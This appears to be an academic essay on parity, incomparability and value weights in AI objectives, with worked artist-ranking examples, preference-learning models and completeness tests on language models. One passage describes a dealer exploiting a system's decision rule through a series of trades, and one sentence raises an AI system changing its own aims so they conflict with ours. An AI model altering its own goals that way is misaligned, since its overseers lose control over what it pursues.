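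Wang proposes a design that resembles the last row of the table. The system would contain several reward functions that give the same aims slightly different weights. If one option scores higher on all of them, the system prefers it, and if the options score equally on all of them, it is indifferent. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. A small improvement to one option usually won't make it score higher on every function, so the system behaves as the small-improvement argument says a person would. Wang presents this as a conceptual proposal and doesn't test whether it is practical.

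### What the chaining argument supports

The chaining argument favours a total order only if we add the Trichotomy Thesis. Together they imply that one of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo. For the correct ranking to be a total order, one of these relations would have to hold between every pair of outcomes, and "at least as good as" would have to be transitive.

A total order requires every pair to be comparable, which is a demanding condition. The difference principle has an exception for the Pareto rule, and some pairs may have no suitable chain connecting them to an easy comparison. Even if chains succeeded for every pair, an engineer couldn't use them to decide between a weight of 0.4 and one of 0.6. Regan, who accepts the Trichotomy Thesis, could believe there is a correct total order and still object to a system that confidently uses the wrong one.

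Designers who don't know the correct weight can make the system uncertain about it. Goodman describes Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that start out uncertain about human values and learn about them from people's choices. Suppose such a system considers every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 equally likely to be correct and maximises the expected score. Its expected scores equal the scores at a weight of 0.5, so the improved Mozart beats Michelangelo by 7.05 to 7.00. Averaging over the weights therefore produces another total order, whereas Wang's design would leave the pair undecided.

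Averaging makes sense if there is a correct weight that we don't know, while Wang's design is for cases where no correct weight exists. The dispute over the Trichotomy Thesis could therefore affect how a machine behaves, even if the machine gets no new information about the artists.

If we instead combine the chain with the small-improvement argument, we get parity, and an accurate objective would leave the artists unranked. But the small-improvement argument alone shows that the objective should leave them unranked. Raz could ask for the same gap in the ranking while denying that the artists are comparable, so the chain affects only whether we describe the gap as parity or incomparability.

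In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that the relation between two options can permit a machine to flip a coin if they are incomparable, or if it is uncertain or indeterminate which is better, but never if they are on a par. The chaining argument is supposed to show that hard cases involve parity and not incomparability, so if she is right, it would have a practical use in deciding whether a machine may flip a coin in such cases.

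This is difficult to accept for small choices. Wang compares Sartre's student with someone choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Flipping a coin seems wrong for the student and fine for the tourist, although in both cases neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. The difference seems to be how much is at stake. Chang allows other reasons to flip a coin, such as saving time, so she could agree about the tourist. But a machine that makes many minor decisions will nearly always have such a reason, so it will rarely matter whether the options are on a par or incomparable.

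If the chaining argument is a sorites, it supports neither a total order nor a partial one, and we would have to decide between them on other grounds. If Broome is right that hard cases are vague, keeping all the admissible weights is a reasonable way to represent what is definitely true. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, treat uncertainty about values in AI design as a problem of vagueness. They also draw on Chang's theory of comparability, but this is awkward because Chang argues that hard cases are not vague.

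A later paper with the same main title, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), applies parity to disagreements between different stakeholders. Suppose one stakeholder uses a weight of 0.4 and another uses 0.6, and the system ranks one artist above another only if both stakeholders do. This is a Pareto rule for stakeholders, and Chang's difference principle doesn't apply to Pareto rules. The chaining argument therefore can't begin unless someone balances the stakeholders' opinions against each other.

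### Whether an objective has to match the truth about value

Goodman argues that AI can't and shouldn't resolve hard choices, because machine learning requires an objective that reduces everything to one number, and no such number can represent options that are on a par. He applies this to fairness, where researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm, many of which conflict. He thinks some of these definitions are on a par, and concludes that people have to commit to one before building it into a system.

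His point about fairness is good and applies to the weights too, but his general conclusion is too strong. A system can contain several numerical objectives and report when they disagree, as in Wang's design, so the whole system can recognise a hard case even though each objective is a total order.

How two goods compare in value also doesn't settle how a system should be designed to choose between them. If Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, choosing either one would be permissible, so a system that uses a weight of 0.5 to choose between them doesn't necessarily choose badly. Its designers could treat the number as a tie-breaker. But the number looks the same whether it reflects a real difference in creativity or an arbitrary decision about weights. People who rely on the system may never learn that the commission could just as reasonably have gone to the other artist.

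### Learning a ranking from forced choices

Engineers don't always set the weights themselves. They often ask people to choose between two options, again and again, and fit a score to the answers. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examine this method. A standard tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which in one common form is:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

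Equal scores make each answer equally likely, and a larger difference makes the answer more predictable. β controls how noisy people's answers are. The model can represent a person who chooses Mozart half the time, but only by giving Mozart and Michelangelo equal scores. A small improvement to Mozart then raises his score above Michelangelo's. Fitting the model therefore imposes a total order, even if the people who answered had no such ranking.

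*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values because people generally can't answer that two options are incomparable. Wang gives the example of someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases.

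Flanigan and Si also studied transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each discussed three choices about who should receive a kidney. Partly with the help of a language model, they coded the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort. They found at least one sign for 18 of the 20 people, and 8 people showed signs in two or more choices. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." We can't tell from these signs why the choices were hard, since someone who thinks one patient has the better claim but can't tell which may also hesitate. But a forced choice would hide the difficulty whatever its cause.

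Their model keeps the evidence for each option separate. A person is *indifferent* when there is little evidence for either option, and *conflicted* when there is plenty for both but neither is far enough ahead. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the thresholds for these two states are zero, so all indecision becomes noise.

We can put the artists into this model by dividing their scores by 10 and giving originality and skill equal importance:

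| Mozart compared with | Evidence for Mozart | Evidence for the other artist | Lead as a share of all the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1), Talentlessi | 0.600 | 0 | 100% |
| (5, 7.6) | 0.200 | 0.130 | 21% |
| (5, 7.7) | 0.200 | 0.135 | 19% |
| (5, 9), Michelangelo | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0% |
| (9.1, 4.9), a near-twin | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0% |

If a decisive answer requires a lead of at least 20 per cent, Mozart stops being better at the same step as in the weights example. But this model also distinguishes Michelangelo from the near-twin. If we set the threshold for indifference at 0.05 in total, the comparison with Michelangelo is a conflict, but the one with the near-twin is not. This distinction could be useful to an incomparabilist who thinks that near-twins are comparable but the two great artists aren't.

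This model doesn't settle whether the goods are comparable, because being indifferent between two goods in the model doesn't mean they are equally good. The evidence for the improved Mozart over the original is only 0.005, so the model makes us indifferent between them, even though the improved Mozart is better at every weight. Chang and an incomparabilist could also agree on which pairs are conflicted but disagree about whether those pairs are comparable.

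Flanigan and Si's remedy is to let people report indecision. In their simulations, such reports could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn how much weight someone gives each feature. When simulated people had to choose and resolved their indecision in ways that didn't match the learning method's assumptions, the method performed much worse on some measures and slightly worse on others. The simulated people were built to follow the researchers' model, so the results show how useful the reports would be if real people fit that model.

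Wang is less optimistic about asking people, because few of them can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. That seems right, but an answer such as "I can't decide" would still stop the system from recording a clear preference where there isn't one, even if nobody knows exactly what the hesitation means.

Wang also discusses the proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) to align AI systems with norms for their particular roles instead of with people's preferences. But the norms for a role can conflict too. A hiring assistant that ought to value both originality and skill would still need some way to weigh them.

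### Measuring completeness in language models

Researchers also give language models forced choices to test whether they have consistent preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that completeness was "near-perfect for most models" in tests involving investment portfolios. This seems to suggest that most models already have something like a total order.

However, in the same tests, models with high completeness didn't always treat two identical portfolios symmetrically. Most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) tended to somewhat favour whichever option came first. A model that consistently picks the first of two identical portfolios gives a clear answer, but that answer can't reflect a preference for the portfolio's contents. If a test counts clear answers as evidence of completeness, forcing models to choose can be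 enough to produce a high score.

The tests found that the odds of a choice moved smoothly, and in one direction, along series of gradually changing options. We would expect this from a total order with some noise, but also from a model that picks a new weight at random between 0.4 and 0.6 each time we ask. Such a model would choose Mozart over the sculptor at (5, 7.6) every time, over the sculptor at (5, 8) about 86 per cent of the time, and over Michelangelo half the time. If we improved Mozart's originality to 9.1, it would choose him over Michelangelo about 53 per cent of the time.

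Those changes are also smooth, although no single weight produces them. So Wang is right to doubt that choices alone can distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty, at least when we look at one pair at a time.

Patterns across many pairs may be more informative. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven models on four tasks. The models' choices were often circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A mixture of several rankings often explained these inconsistencies better than a single utility function did.

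A mixture can produce circles even if every ranking in it is a total order. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose an AI system chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Fitting a single scoring function to these choices would treat the cycle as noise. Chawla and colleagues warn that methods which treat a model's preferences as a single function may average over coherent rankings that different users would endorse.

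This supports using several rankings to describe a model, but it doesn't show that any two options are incomparable or on a par for the model. We also can't infer from how models choose which objective they should have.

### Making decisions with an incomplete ranking

A total order has a practical advantage because it always gives an answer. A self-driving car can't stop to deliberate whenever two paths are hard to compare. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) proposes partially ordered objectives for cases in which people are torn between aims they can't trade off. It concedes that the biggest difficulty is knowing how a system with such an objective should act.

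An AI system doesn't need a total order to be decisive, because its rule for choosing can be separate from its ranking. Sen's rule, for instance, permits any option that no other option beats, so a system that follows it can pick one of these at random and act immediately. In the weights example, it would never choose Talentlessi over Mozart, but it might choose either Mozart or Michelangelo.

An AI system does need a reasonably informative partial order. Engineers sometimes use *Pareto optimisation*, which discards an option only if the Pareto rule ranks another above it. Wang objects that this method can't distinguish hard choices from easy ones in which the worse option has some trivial advantage. Limiting the weights avoids this problem, as it did for the sculptor at (5, 5.1), but someone has to choose the limits.

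There is a more worrying objection to Sen's rule. If the system applies it to each offer separately, someone could exploit the system through a series of trades. Imagine that it has commissioned Mozart, and a dealer offers to replace the artist several times:

| Artist | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mozart (9, 5) | 6.60 | 7.40 |
| (3.1, 9) | 6.64 | 5.46 |
| (8.5, 1) | 4.00 | 5.50 |
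| (1, 6.1) | 4.06 | 3.04 |
| (4.5, 1) | 2.40 | 3.10 |
| (1, 3.4) | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| (2.7, 1) | 1.68 | 2.02 |

Each artist scores slightly higher than the one before at one weight and much lower at the other, so the two are unranked and the rule permits every swap. After six swaps, the system has exchanged Mozart for someone only a little better than Talentlessi. If it had used only the weight of 0.5, it would have refused the first offer, since Mozart scores 7.00 and the first replacement scores 6.05.

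This is an advantage of total orders, but there are other ways to avoid the loss. The simplest is for the system to keep what it has unless the alternative is better. It would then refuse the first offer, because the replacement isn't better than Mozart. But it might also miss good opportunities. It would refuse to exchange Mozart for Michelangelo even if it knew that someone would later exchange Michelangelo for the improved Mozart.

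A more flexible rule is for the system to remember the options it has given up and never accept anything worse than one of them. It could swap Mozart for the artist at (3.1, 9), but it would refuse the next offer, because the artist at (8.5, 1) is worse than Mozart. It could still take Mozart back. The rule prevents the loss without requiring the system to rank Mozart against Michelangelo. To take advantage of future offers, the system could also compare whole series of trades and reject any that ends with something worse than it could otherwise have had.

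An AI system may not be able to rely on memory for protection. A dealer may be able to repeat the trick if someone restarts the system, or if the dealer trades with several copies that don't share records. A total order is more robust because it doesn't need a record of past offers. But being able to compare every pair of options isn't enough to prevent exploitation. A system with circular preferences, like those in the example of A, B and C, might pay for each swap and end up where it started.

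The rule about past options would also forbid a career change that Chang defends, in which someone accepts a loss to move from interior design to banking. But a system that awards commissions isn't changing direction in life and has no comparable reason to accept a loss. An AI system may therefore need a stricter rule than people do.

### Handing hard choices to people

Chang instead prefers a system that flags hard choices for people to make. In the New Statesman (2021), she objected that AI is built on the assumption that one option must be better or the two must be equally good. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project she leads that uses simplified "toy" models to test an alternative. In recruitment, for instance, the system would flag a hard choice between two candidates, and the hiring committee would clarify which values matter most. The committee's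 answer would also affect how the system handles later choices.

Handing hard choices to a person suits recruitment better than driving. Wang points out that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could be dangerous. There may also be no time to ask anyone in financial trading and some areas of medicine. Wang also considers letting a system resolve hard choices by changing its own aims, as people sometimes do, but warns that its new aims might conflict with ours.

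Asking people also affects the objective. Suppose a committee chooses Michelangelo over Mozart, and the system responds by ruling out every weight above 0.5. It will then favour Michelangelo in every later choice between the two. Each further answer may narrow the range again, and enough of them could leave the system with something very close to a total order. The committee may want this if it has committed itself to valuing skill more highly. If the committee only wanted to fill one commission, the system should record the choice without changing the weights.
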